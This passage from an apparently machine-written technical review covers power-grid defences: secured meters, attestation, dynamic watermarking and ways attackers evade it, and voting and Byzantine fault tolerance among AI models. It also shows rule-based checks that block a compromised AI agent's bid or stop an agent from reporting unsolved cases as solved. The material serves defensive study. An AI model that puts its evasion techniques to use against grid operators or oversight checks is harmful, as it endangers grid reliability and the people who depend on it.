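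Securing 56 of 80 meters would probably take a utility years, and the order of the work affects how much of the grid is exposed in the meantime. If engineers pick meters at random, an attacker may still be able to falsify many of the angles until late in the project. Bi and Zhang's method can extend the secured paths in stages, starting with the most important buses and reusing the meters from earlier stages. Finding the minimum number of meters exactly is slow on large grids, and they projected that it would take more than five days for a 300-bus case. An approximate method took under two seconds on the same case, and on the 57-bus grid its best setting used about one meter more than the minimum.

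These results come from the simplified linear model. Bi and Zhang argue that the results also hold for the full equations as long as the attacker falsifies only angles. If the attacker also falsifies voltage magnitudes, the selected meters may still provide protection but might no longer be the smallest possible set.

A utility that can't afford to secure a full basic set can still make attacks harder. Kim and Poor (2011), in *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids*, proposed a greedy method that picks one meter at a time. It simulates an attack on each bus, given the meters already secured, and lists every attack that needs fewer meters than a target number. The next meter to secure is the one that appears most often in those attacks. The method repeats these steps until every simulated attack needs at least the target number of meters.

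Cui, Han and colleagues (2012), including Kim and Poor, report tests on grids of 30 to 300 buses. On the 57-bus grid, securing 25 per cent of the measurements meant an attacker had to control at least 15 meters, about five times as many as with no protection. Securing the first 10 per cent raised the requirement by only a few meters. The researchers suggest this is because many of the unknowns affect very few meters, so each secured meter protects only a small part of the grid.

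The figure of 15 could be too high. Finding the attack that needs the fewest meters is computationally very hard, so the simulated attacker uses an approximation that may miss it. The greedy approach itself seems to lose little, since Fan (2015), in *Sparse Malicious False Data Injection Attacks and Defense Mechanisms in Smart Grids*, found that a greedy search for meters to protect did almost as well as trying every combination. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) uses the grid's structure instead of a simulated attacker. It finds critical sets of meters and secures a different meter in each critical set smaller than the target.

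Operators can also save money by securing only enough PMUs to prevent attacks that would cause outages. *Preventing Outages under Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attack with Secured PMUs* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who disconnects a line and falsifies readings to hide it. Unaware of the disconnection, the control centre then dispatches generators incorrectly and may overload other lines. In one simulation on a 118-bus grid without secured PMUs, an attack that disconnected a single line eventually caused outages on 82 lines. Preventing these overloads took 71 per cent fewer secured PMUs than making every angle observable.

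The saving depends on assuming that the attacker cannot falsify generator output and has to keep the false loads within normal fluctuations. It also leaves some stealthy injections possible. A utility might accept that if the remaining attacks would only raise its costs, but it would need other ways to detect them.

### Why the minimum is not enough

A basic set has no spare readings, so losing any one reading in it breaks the guarantee. In the three-bus grid with P12 and P13 secured, an attacker who takes over the device that reports P13 can raise P13 and P23 together, which is the original stealthy injection.

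A failed sensor causes a similar problem without any break-in. If the P13 meter stops working, P23 is the only reading left that depends on θ3. Since P23 isn't secured, an attacker can set it to anything without leaving a residual. The same happens if the operator takes line 1–3 out of service, because P13 is then zero whatever the angles are.

Securing all three meters solves these problems because the other two still determine both angles if the utility loses any one. In general, a secured set tolerates the loss of any k readings if the remaining rows of H_S have full column rank whichever k are lost. Grid operators already plan for the loss of any single line or generator, and it seems reasonable to apply the same standard to the secured meters.

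Where the budget doesn't allow spares, choosing a better basic set can still limit the damage. *Managing False Data Injection Attacks During Contingency of Secured Meters* (2019) proves that if the set is badly chosen, the most severe attacks become possible when the protection of just one meter fails. The choice matters because an attacker who compromises a meter at the far end of a secured path may be able to shift the angle at one bus, while one who compromises a meter next to the reference may be able to shift every angle beyond it.

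In *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection*, Elnour, Saleh and colleagues (2026) planned for spare sensors from the start. Their program chose sensor locations while training an AI model to detect attacks, and penalised layouts in which too few sensors covered a bus. When they simulated sensor failures, their layouts improved the detector's accuracy by 4.8 per cent on average, compared with 3 per cent for other placement methods. The gain is modest, and a trained detector doesn't provide the guarantee that a secured basic set does.

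Spare meters don't help if the control centre uses the wrong H. Suppose line 1–3 trips in the three-bus grid, so all the power for bus 3 flows through bus 2. The true readings become P12 = 0.3, P13 = 0 and P23 = 0.3. If an attacker falsifies the switch position to show the line in service, the estimator still applies P13 = P12 + P23. The attacker then only has to change P23 to −0.3 to make the residual zero, even though the P12 and P13 readings are secure and true. The operator would conclude that bus 3 is feeding 0.3 into the grid when it is drawing 0.3.

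If all three flows were secured, the false switch position would leave a large residual. A utility with only a basic set therefore needs to secure its switch positions as well as its measurements.

### Protecting the device behind the key

So far, a secured meter has meant one that reports what it measures, which requires protecting the device itself. A common first step is to store the key in a tamper-resistant chip that computes tags but never releases the key. An attacker who takes over the device's software then can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but can still make the chip tag false readings for as long as they control the device. Many of these chips are also too slow to tag 4,000 frames a second, so a merging unit might have to keep the group key in its main processor and use the chip only for the long-term key.

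The next step is to check the software, and *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes three techniques for this. With secure boot, the device starts from a small piece of code that nobody can change, which verifies the next piece of software before handing over control. Measured boot records a hash of each piece as it loads. With remote attestation, a server elsewhere checks the device's software, typically by sending the device a fresh random number. The device returns this number and its recorded hashes, both signed with a key in protected hardware, and the server compares the hashes with those of approved software.

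Secure boot would not have kept the Polish RTUs working after attackers corrupted their firmware in 2025, but it would have prevented modified firmware from running and reporting false readings.

*Ensuring a Secure and Resilient Smart Grid* (2015), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that attestation can detect even unknown malware, because any change to the running code changes its signature. It cites a demonstration on SCADA devices. However, approved firmware can also report false readings if its settings are wrong. If someone changes a relay's current transformer ratio setting from 1,000:1 to 2,000:1, the relay will report twice the true current. Attestation therefore has to cover such settings too, and the utility must update the server's list whenever an engineer changes one legitimately.

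*Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026) describes a design in which the server checks each meter when the meter sends its scheduled data, and again after a software update. Malware that arrived after one check and removed itself before the next could escape detection. A meter that fails a check goes on a blacklist. This is sensible for one household meter among thousands, but blacklisting a merging unit removes a reading that the secured set may depend on, which is another reason to have spares.

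None of these techniques detects tampering with the instrument transformer or its wiring.

### Adding a secret signal to the controls

Physical watermarking can detect some attacks that begin outside the device. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and checks for the effect in the sensor readings. In *Dynamic Watermarking*, Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) explain why the signal has to be secret. Without a secret signal, a dishonest sensor could ignore the real system and report values from a simulation with the same statistical behaviour, and the controller couldn't tell the difference. To pass the check, the readings have to reflect random changes that the attacker doesn't know about.

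The simplest case has one reading, y, and one control signal, u. Each new value depends on the last one, on the control signal and on random disturbances w:

y[t+1] = αy[t] + β(u[t] + s[t]) + w[t+1]

Here s is the secret signal, and α and β describe the system. The sensor reports z, which should equal y. The controller subtracts everything it can predict from the reported value:

r[t+1] = z[t+1] − αz[t] − β(u[t] + s[t])

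If the sensor is honest, only the disturbance remains, so r = w. This leads to two tests over a long series of readings:

1. The average of r² should equal the normal variance of the disturbance, σ_w².
2. The average of s[t]r[t+1] should be zero, because the disturbance has nothing to do with the secret signal.

When an attacker replays old readings, those readings contain the effect of an old secret signal, but the controller subtracts the effect of the current one. If the controller calculates u from the latest reading, the effect of u cancels out. The average of r² then rises to σ_w² + 2β²σ_s², where σ_s² is the variance of the secret signal, and the average in the second test falls from zero to −βσ_s².

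The controller has to average over many readings to distinguish this from chance. After T readings, random variation in the second average is about σ_sσ_w/√T. The effect of the replay is three times as large once T reaches

T = 9σ_w² / (β²σ_s²)

If the secret signal moves the reading by a fifth as much as ordinary disturbances do, T is 225, which takes seven and a half minutes at one reading every two seconds. With simple proportional control, the signal increases the variance of the true output by 4 per cent. Halving the signal reduces this increase to 1 per cent but quadruples the detection time to half an hour.

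*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) points out that a watermark inevitably makes control worse because it disturbs the physical system. The paper derives a limit on how much control worsens in nonlinear systems such as real grids.

### Watermarking automatic generation control

In *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control*, Huang, Satchidanandan and colleagues (2017) tested the method in simulations of a grid with four control areas and another with 140 buses. They added the secret signal to the commands that adjust generator output every two seconds. This required a change to the control centre's software but no new hardware at the generators. On the four-area grid, the signal increased the variance of the commands by 0.26 per cent and that of the frequency by 1.73 per cent.

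The test results were computed every 60 seconds, and the alarm threshold was set at seven times their level in normal operation. Separate trials covered three kinds of attack: replaying old readings, adding noise within the normal range, and rescaling the reported flow between areas so that the controller destabilised the grid. The alarm went off within about a minute each time. In one of the destabilising attacks, an operator watching the reported readings might have noticed nothing unusual for about six minutes.

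Detection was faster than the watermark alone would explain. By the rough formula above, a 1.73 per cent increase in variance would reveal a full replay after about 520 readings, or 17 minutes, but these alarms needed only 30 readings. This is probably because each attack falsified either the frequency or a flow and left the other readings true, which made the readings inconsistent with each other. Huang and colleagues' detection results also come from the first test, which reacts to any such inconsistency. The simulations are therefore good evidence for the combined method but weaker evidence of how fast it would detect an attacker who replaced every reading.

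The detector also needs to know the load fluctuations across the whole grid. The simulation used their exact values, but a real control centre would have to estimate them, partly from measurements that an attacker might falsify. Errors in those estimates would add to r and require a higher alarm threshold, a larger watermark or more time.

*DynaMark* (2025), which applies watermarking to industrial machine tools, measures performance more clearly. It fixes the false-alarm rate and reports the detection delay, watermark strength and deviation from normal operation. Similar figures for real generators would help a utility decide whether watermarking is worth the wear and lost efficiency.

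### How attackers can get past a watermark

Huang and colleagues can guarantee eventual detection only if the generators carry out the commands they are sent. The signal s must also stay secret. An attacker who can read the commands and knows both the control rule and the readings can calculate u and subtract it from the command to find s. They could then simulate readings with the correct watermark. A MAC doesn't prevent this because it leaves the message readable, so a utility that watermarks its commands has to encrypt them as well.

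An attacker may not need to find the signal, because adding a constant error d to the true reading leaves the watermark intact. The reading still responds to the controls. In the simple system above, r becomes w + (1 − α)d, and the second test doesn't react. If the process changes slowly, with α = 0.99, an error as large as a typical disturbance increases the average of r² by only 0.01 per cent. Testing the average of r itself would be more sensitive, but at the same margin as before it would still take 90,000 readings, or about two days. Small errors in the model of the grid could easily hide such a change.

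*Simple Cracking of (Noise-Based) Dynamic Watermarking in Smart Grids* (2024) goes further and argues that attackers can defeat noise-based watermarks in general.

An alarm doesn't show which sensor is giving false readings either. Huang and colleagues propose switching off automatic generation control and sending people to inspect the sensors. They expect the generators' own governors to keep the frequency between 59.96 and 60.04 Hz in the meantime. But an attacker could then disable the controller by sending obviously false readings to set off the alarm.

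Watermarking also works only for readings that the controller can influence. Small changes in the output of a few generators may be visible in the frequency and in nearby flows, but noise would hide them on a distant distribution line. For such lines, a state estimator still needs secured meters or an independent source of data.

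## How several AI models check one another

Authentication, secured meters and watermarks test the measurements, whereas a cross-check between models tests the decision. There are four main ways to arrange such a cross-check.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What the check compares | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | The same readings for every copy | Outputs, which should match | A failed or compromised computer, a corrupted copy of the model |
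| Different models | The same readings for every model | Outputs, within a tolerance | The above, and errors peculiar to one model's design or training |
| Proposer and reviewer | Readings for both, plus the first model's proposal for the reviewer | The proposal and the reviewer's own assessment | Mistakes that the reviewer can recognise |
| Model and physics calculation | The proposal, the loads and a description of the network | The proposal, the power-flow equations and equipment limits | Impossible or unsafe proposals |

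### Copies, different models and reviewers

Three computers can run identical copies of a trained model on the same readings. Any disagreement beyond small rounding differences between processors means that something is wrong with one of the computers. But the copies share every weakness of the model. If the training data never included a winter evening with two lines out of service, all three may agree on the same wrong answer when one occurs. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) gives the example of the Space Shuttle. Its four main computers ran the same software, so a fifth ran independently written software in case the others shared a bug.

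All the voting models can also be different from the start, an approach software engineers call N-version programming. AI models can differ in architecture, training data or supplier. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested every possible group of three from 48 programs written by AI agents. Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, even though the programs' faults were correlated.

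Checking a plan is often easier than making one, so a reviewer doesn't have to solve the whole problem again. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system for industrial plants that uses this kind of review. One language-model agent proposes corrective actions, a second tests them in a simulation of the plant, and a third decides whether they are safe before they are carried out on the real equipment. If the third agent rejects the plan, the system reports to the first agent which limit the plan would have broken, and that agent tries again.

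If the first model proposes a wrong action in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewer misses a fifth of those errors, wrong actions reach the grid in 1 per cent of cases. If the reviewer also rejects 2 per cent of good proposals, it blocks a good action in another 1.9 per cent of cases. A reviewer that reads the first model's reasoning may repeat its mistake, so it is probably better to show the reviewer only the readings and the proposed action.

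### Checking a proposal against physics

A physics calculation can show that a model's answer is wrong even when the right answer is unknown. Suppose a neural network for the three-bus grid from earlier receives the true demand of 0.3 at bus 3 and predicts angles of −0.1 at bus 2 and −0.25 at bus 3. Those angles would send 0.25 along line 1–3 and 0.15 along line 2–3. Bus 3 would receive 0.4, which is 0.1 more than it draws, so the prediction must be wrong. *Residual Power Flow for Neural Solvers* (2026) found that such mismatches made a neural solver's least accurate predictions easy to spot.

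However, the calculation can't detect a false load. The readings in the stealthy injection described earlier fit a possible state of the grid, so if a neural network predicts that state, the calculation shows no mismatch.

*GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with a conventional solver. The network estimates the cheapest generator outputs and voltages that would serve the load within all limits. Its estimate may still break a limit slightly, so the solver either uses it as a starting point for the full problem or looks for the nearest valid settings.

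On a synthetic grid with 10,000 buses, the full solver found a solution in all 100 test cases. It needed at most 87 iterations in 90 of them, compared with 295 from the standard starting point. Finding the nearest valid settings usually took no more than 45 iterations, and those settings cost 0.57 per cent more than the optimum. At roughly half a second per iteration, 45 iterations take over 20 seconds, which is fast enough for dispatch decisions but too slow for damping oscillations.

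The solver also exposed a bad model when it failed from all 100 of its starting points, before Bhan and colleagues had adapted the network to this grid with 100 solved examples.

### Votes, medians and tolerance bands

A majority vote works well for discrete actions, such as whether to open a breaker, but not for setpoints, because two good models will rarely produce exactly the same number. Engineers could combine model outputs the way GE's turbine controllers combine their three channels of input data. According to *Mark VIe and Mark VIeS Control Systems Volume I*, the controllers take a two-out-of-three vote on logical values and the median of numerical ones. They also raise an alarm if a numerical value is too far from the median. The limit is nominally 5 per cent, but engineers can change it for each signal.

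Suppose three models propose that a device supply 12, 12.5 and 19 MVAr of reactive power, which grid operators use to raise or lower voltage. If the device can supply anything from 0 to 30 MVAr, a 5 per cent tolerance is 1.5 MVAr. The median proposal is 12.5 MVAr. The proposal of 12 is within the tolerance of the median, while 19 is 6.5 MVAr away and sets off the alarm.

The average of all three would be 14.5, which is outside the tolerance of every proposal. The median also limits the effect of one faulty model. Whatever the third model proposes, the median stays between 12 and 12.5, whereas a proposal of 30 would raise the average to 18.2. But if two models are wrong in the same direction, the median moves with them and the alarm flags the correct model as faulty.

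The proposal of 19 MVAr may not be wrong, despite the alarm. Suppose the voltage is at 0.93 of its nominal value and each MVAr raises it by 0.005. The three proposals would bring it to 0.99, 0.9925 and 1.025, all within a typical permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05. The third model may have proposed a higher voltage to reduce line losses. The controller should therefore check each proposal against the grid's limits before treating its model as faulty.

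Valid actions can differ much more than this when a plan has several parts. Bhan and colleagues point out that the valid settings of a grid can form separate regions. Two models may then choose settings from different regions, and a compromise between them may be invalid.

Taking the median of each part of a plan separately can also fail. Suppose three generators must produce 100 MW together, and three models propose the following plans.

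| | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Model 2 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Model 3 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Median of each column | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Each model's plan is valid, but the medians leave the grid 40 MW short. Voting on each switch in a switching plan can fail in the same way. Comparing whole plans is safer. So is having one model propose a plan that the others accept or reject, an option deVadoss and Artzt suggest. Language models also need to write their plans in a fixed format, since two texts can describe the same action in different words. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to write switching plans in a restricted grammar that other software can read and verify.

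Some systems give better models more weight. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) bases the weights on each model's reliability and its confidence in the answer. In a grid, past reliability seems the safer basis, because a compromised model could report high confidence.

### How much voting reduces errors

Suppose each of three models chooses wrongly between two actions in 5 per cent of cases, independently of the others. With p = 0.05, exactly two models err with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three err with probability p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

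3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7 per cent, a seventh of the rate for one model.

Now suppose a fifth of each model's errors share one cause, such as a gap in training data that all three used. This is a common-cause failure. It makes all three models wrong together in 1 per cent of cases. In the other 99 per cent, each errs independently with a probability of about 4 per cent, so the majority is wrong with probability

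0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.04² − 2 × 0.04³) ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5 per cent. The shared cause has doubled the error rate, and extra models do little to bring it down again.

| Share of each model's errors with one common cause | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If the models' errors are independent, going from three models to five cuts the error rate by more than four fifths. If a fifth of the errors share a cause, the same change cuts the rate by little more than a quarter, and the rate stays at or above 1 per cent however many models are added.

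*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring this loss by dividing the improvement from voting by the improvement expected if the models' errors were independent. In the example with three models and a fifth of errors shared, voting achieves 83 per cent of the expected improvement. The next section looks at the evidence on how much real models' errors overlap.

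If there are more than two possible actions, two wrong models may choose different actions. There is then no majority, which is usually safer than a majority for the wrong action.

If all three models must agree before the grid acts, independent errors lead to a wrong action in only 0.01 per cent of cases. But the models disagree in 14 per cent of cases, and the controller then needs another way to decide. deVadoss and Artzt suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones.

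The right threshold also depends on which mistake is worse. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. A bag may be the most likely answer, but a mistake could kill someone, so a single warning might justify braking. Protection engineers face a similar choice. If any one of several relays can open a breaker, a fault is less likely to go uncleared, but a single compromised relay can cause an outage.

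### The 3f + 1 rule

A simple vote works only if whoever counts it is honest. If each model counts the votes for itself, a compromised model can send different votes to different peers. Suppose one honest model votes to open a line, another votes to keep it closed, and a compromised third model sends each of them a matching vote. Each honest model then counts a two-to-one majority for its own choice, so the two act in opposite ways. Computer scientists call arbitrary and possibly malicious behaviour like the third model's a Byzantine fault.

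Byzantine fault tolerance lets n voters settle on one decision even if up to f of them are faulty. In general it requires n to be at least 3f + 1, for the following reasons:

1. The f faulty voters may never reply, so the rest must be able to decide with n − f votes.
2. Any two groups of n − f voters have at least n − 2f members in common.
3. An honest voter won't support two conflicting decisions. If the two groups always share an honest member, they can't reach different decisions. This requires n − 2f to be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

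To tolerate one faulty voter, the system needs four voters, three of which must agree. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is not faulty.

deVadoss and Artzt propose using this method for AI models. In the best-known version, a leader proposes an action, the others confirm to one another that they have all received the same proposal, and then they commit to it. If the leader fails, they choose another. Tolerating one faulty model takes four times the computing power of running a single model, and the rounds of messages add delay.

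The guarantee assumes that no more than f voters are faulty at once, that voters can verify who sent each message, and that messages eventually arrive. For AI models, the first condition is the hardest to meet. As deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge, a design flaw that affects more than f models at once voids the guarantee.

The rule also protects only against faulty voters, not against false inputs. If four honest models receive the same false readings, they will all act on them, and the protocol will still have worked correctly, because its purpose is to make honest voters agree.

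### Protection relays that vote

In *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations*, Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues apply the idea to conventional protection relays. They noticed that a breaker needs only the latest order, so the relays don't have to agree on a full sequence of events. If a trusted device at the breaker counts the votes and at most f relays are compromised, f + 1 matching orders are enough, because at least one must come from an honest relay.

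The system also periodically restarts relays from a clean state to remove intruders. If k relays may be restarting while f are compromised, it needs 2f + k + 1 relays, while the usual Byzantine method would need 3f + 2k + 1. With f and k both equal to 1, that is four relays instead of six, and each relay costs tens of thousands of dollars.

In the simpler of two versions, each relay signs its order and adds the current time. The device at the breaker acts once it has two matching orders less than a millisecond old. In the other version, the relays first combine their signatures, so the device has only one to check. This leaves less for an attacker to exploit at the device, but it takes longer.

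Bommareddy and colleagues tested both versions with four emulated relays and a limit of 4.167 milliseconds, a quarter of a cycle at 60 Hz.

| | Breaker device counts votes | Relays combine signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no faults | 0.8 ms | 2.0 ms |
| Average, one relay compromised and one restarting | 0.9 ms | 2.3 ms |
| Slowest, one relay compromised and one restarting | 2.9 ms | 5.0 ms |
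| Actions over the limit in that condition | None in a million | 2 in a million |

The results show that voting can be fast enough for a relay, but not that it protects against false measurements, since the researchers explicitly assume that an attacker can't manipulate the sampled values. Authentication would have to ensure that a network attacker can't do so.

The relays also need to differ from one another. Johns Hopkins University's *Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Systems* explains that if all the machines run the same programs in the same environment, one exploit works against all of them. In 2022 Sandia National Laboratories ran a simulated attack on the system with relays from Siemens, GE and Hitachi Energy. *ByzSec* (Bonebrake, Cardenas et al., 2024) describes a related design that met the performance requirements of a protection scheme for 345 kV equipment.

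The same group had already built Spire, a SCADA system whose control-centre computers vote on data and decisions. Power Magazine reported that Sandia's team took over a conventional system within a couple of hours but couldn't disrupt Spire in three days, even with access to its code and one of its computers. The developers then tested Spire at a mothballed power plant in Honolulu.

Voting doesn't deal with a compromised computer that sends correct messages late. *GeoShield* (2025) gives each computer a score that falls when its messages are delayed. In a test with two virtual substations, a compromised computer could delay no more than one message in 66 without being detected.

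### Voting controllers already in service

Some grids have used voting controllers for years, though these follow fixed rules instead of using learned models. *Implementing a Dual Triple Modular Redundant Country-Wide Special Protection System* (Lewis, Day and Rodriguez, 2016) describes Taiwan's system, which disconnects generators or customers when the loss of major lines threatens to destabilise the grid. Each installation has two sets of three controllers, and the three in each set use identical input data.

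The controllers use two-out-of-three voting for switch positions and other yes-or-no inputs. They average numerical inputs, excluding any outside an allowed range, and suspend the logic if none are within it. They also vote in advance on which actions to take after each possible event.

Two of the three Taiwanese installations add a physical check. A relay lets the orders through only if the generators' measured output has fallen quickly enough to confirm that the lines have tripped. If that measurement takes a different route from the controllers' other inputs, the check can stop a wrong order that all three controllers agree on.

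The Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming has had a similar system since 2009, also with two sets of three controllers. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2021) explain in *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* that the system reduces generation when a line to the west fails. In some cases it must disconnect generators within five cycles, or 83 milliseconds at 60 Hz.

These systems are good evidence that voting is practical in grid control, but weaker evidence that it would work among AI models, because controllers that follow the same written rules on the same data should agree almost exactly. Learned models from different suppliers would disagree more often, so engineers would need wider tolerances, which would let more errors through.

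### Learned controllers in simulation

Most grid systems built on language models rely on a physics check rather than a vote among the models. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to plan how to correct overloaded lines and abnormal voltages. Software tries the plan on a simulated copy of the grid and recalculates the power flows. If the plan doesn't help, the software undoes it and the language model tries again.

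On test grids of up to 69 buses, four of the six language models solved every case, while two smaller ones solved 63 and 44 per cent. These figures measure how often the planner succeeded, not how many bad plans the check caught. The faster of the successful models took just under 6 seconds and the slower ones more than 16. The permitted actions included installing batteries, which a control room can't do during an emergency, so the results may be more relevant to planning than to real-time control.

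*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a general rule. A language model may choose and run calculations, but the system reports a number only if it came from a trusted solver and passed a separate check. In one of the paper's tests, an agent tried to repair 39 simulated cases in which the loss of equipment had pushed the grid beyond its limits. It fully repaired 17 and reduced the total number of violations by 52 per cent. The check can stop the system from presenting the other 22 cases as solved, though it can't improve a poor plan.

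Voting among learned models is closer to a proposal than to an established practice. The US Energy Department's Grid Modernization Laboratory Consortium lists a project to combine voting relays with an AI system that would decide how much to trust each vote. The project's objectives include field tests on transmission equipment.

### What Grid-Guard compares

Grid-Guard, a design from February 2026, has several layers of checks, but none compares one AI model with another. *Lifecycle-Integrated Security for AI-Cloud Convergence in Cyber-Physical Infrastructure* (Rashid, Gurung and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grid-Guard would respond to a hypothetical attack on a transmission operator.

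The first check compares incoming readings with physics and with other sensors. In the scenario, a compromised RTU reports that the frequency has dropped by 0.6 Hz. A drop that large would require a sudden load change of 800 MW, and reference PMUs show a deviation of less than 0.05 Hz, so the system rejects the data. The check relies on the swing equation, which relates frequency to the imbalance between generation and load. Rashid and colleagues' version gives the size of the frequency change, although the actual equation gives its rate, so a working check would need a series of readings over time.

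The second check compares an AI agent's actions with fixed rules. For example, the agent tries to bid $9,000 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $42. The rules cap bids at 15 per cent above the average of the past hour, here $48.30, so the software blocks the bid. Because this software doesn't use a language model, an attacker can't get around the limit with a persuasive message. But the software would allow a harmful bid of $48 and could block a legitimate bid during a real shortage.

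Rashid and colleagues traced the attack through the design on paper. They have not deployed or benchmarked the design, so the scenario shows what each check is for but not its false-alarm rate or recall.

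## Why redundant models make the same mistakes

A majority vote among three models cuts a 5 per cent error rate to 0.7 per cent, but only if the models err independently. Engineers made the same assumption about ordinary software long before AI. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 was comparing two separately written programs to control its flaps, and Swedish railways used the same method for signals.

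### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

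Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But several programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed in 1 per cent of cases, which is more than any of them did, independent errors would make eight fail together only about once in five billion cases.

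The students hadn't copied from each other, but they gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had caused them the most trouble.

### How hard cases weaken a vote

Models can fail together simply because the same situations are difficult for all of them, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose a grid model is wrong 1 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions and 41 per cent of the time in difficult ones, such as a storm with two lines out. If one situation in ten is difficult, the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time overall. Three such models whose errors are independent within each kind of situation will all be wrong at once about 0.69 per cent of the time, roughly 55 times as often as if their errors were independent overall.

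| | Ordinary (90% of cases) | Difficult (10% of cases) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model wrong | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Majority of three wrong | 0.03% | 37% | 3.7% |

The vote almost eliminates errors in ordinary conditions, where there were already few, but does little to reduce them in difficult ones. If the models were wrong more than half the time in difficult conditions, voting would make errors there more common.

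Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for two models, following earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee. If b(x) and t(x) are the probabilities that each model fails in situation x, then

P(both fail) = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all situations and Cov, the covariance, is positive if the two models tend to find the same situations hard. In the example, independence would give 0.25 per cent and the covariance adds 1.44, so two models fail together almost seven times as often as expected.

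### The same test with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats the 1986 experiment with AI. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models and asked each to write one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-case test, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million random cases.

The measure of correlation is the one from 1986. Each program's own failure rate is used to calculate E, the number of cases in which two or more programs should fail together by chance. If K is the number observed, then for rare failures

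z ≈ (K − E) / √E

gives the excess in standard deviations. E was 115 and K was 429, so z was about 29. Chance can't plausibly explain a value above 4 or 5.

Voting still helped, as described in the previous section, but the average of 131 failures per group of three combines two very different outcomes. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed in an average of 416 cases each, nearly all of the 429 cases in which more than one program failed. This fits a single cluster of about 18 programs that nearly always fail on the same inputs. Voting gives almost no benefit to a group with at least two programs from the cluster, and the remaining groups almost never fail. If errors had been independent, the average group would have failed in about 0.3 cases.

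The researchers traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. In grid control, an ambiguous operating rule, or a wrong line rating that every model receives, would probably cause shared failures too.

### Less than half the expected gain

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026) covers many more problems. The researchers had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then measured how far the failures of each remaining pair overlapped. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, chance alone would make them share

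E = F₁F₂ / T

failures. The score Z is the observed overlap minus E, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. For instance, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, E is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.7. If they fail the same three, Z is 3.

The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Most of this difference is probably because there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Dividing Z by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, gives the standard correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent errors. On that scale the scores are roughly 0.7 and 0.8, both very high.

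Simulated majority votes achieved the following shares of the gain expected under independence.

| Programs in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 43% | 44% |
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| All in one programming language | 37% | 37% |
| All from one style of prompt | 41% | 42% |

Using different models helped most, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. But even the best pair of strong models solved only 97 per cent of problems, and the better model in that pair solved 98 per cent alone. An operator should therefore compare any proposed voting system with its best single model before paying for the others.

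Different symptoms can also have the same cause. The researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same error: they used overall totals instead of checking how the input was arranged.

### Models that share data or inputs

Grid software forecasts or classifies more often than it writes programs. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) studied models that predict or classify in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. For numerical predictions, they define the error as the true value minus the predicted one and calculate the ordinary correlation between two models' errors. For classification, where an answer is either right or wrong, they use a related coefficient, φK, which can also detect non-linear relationships.

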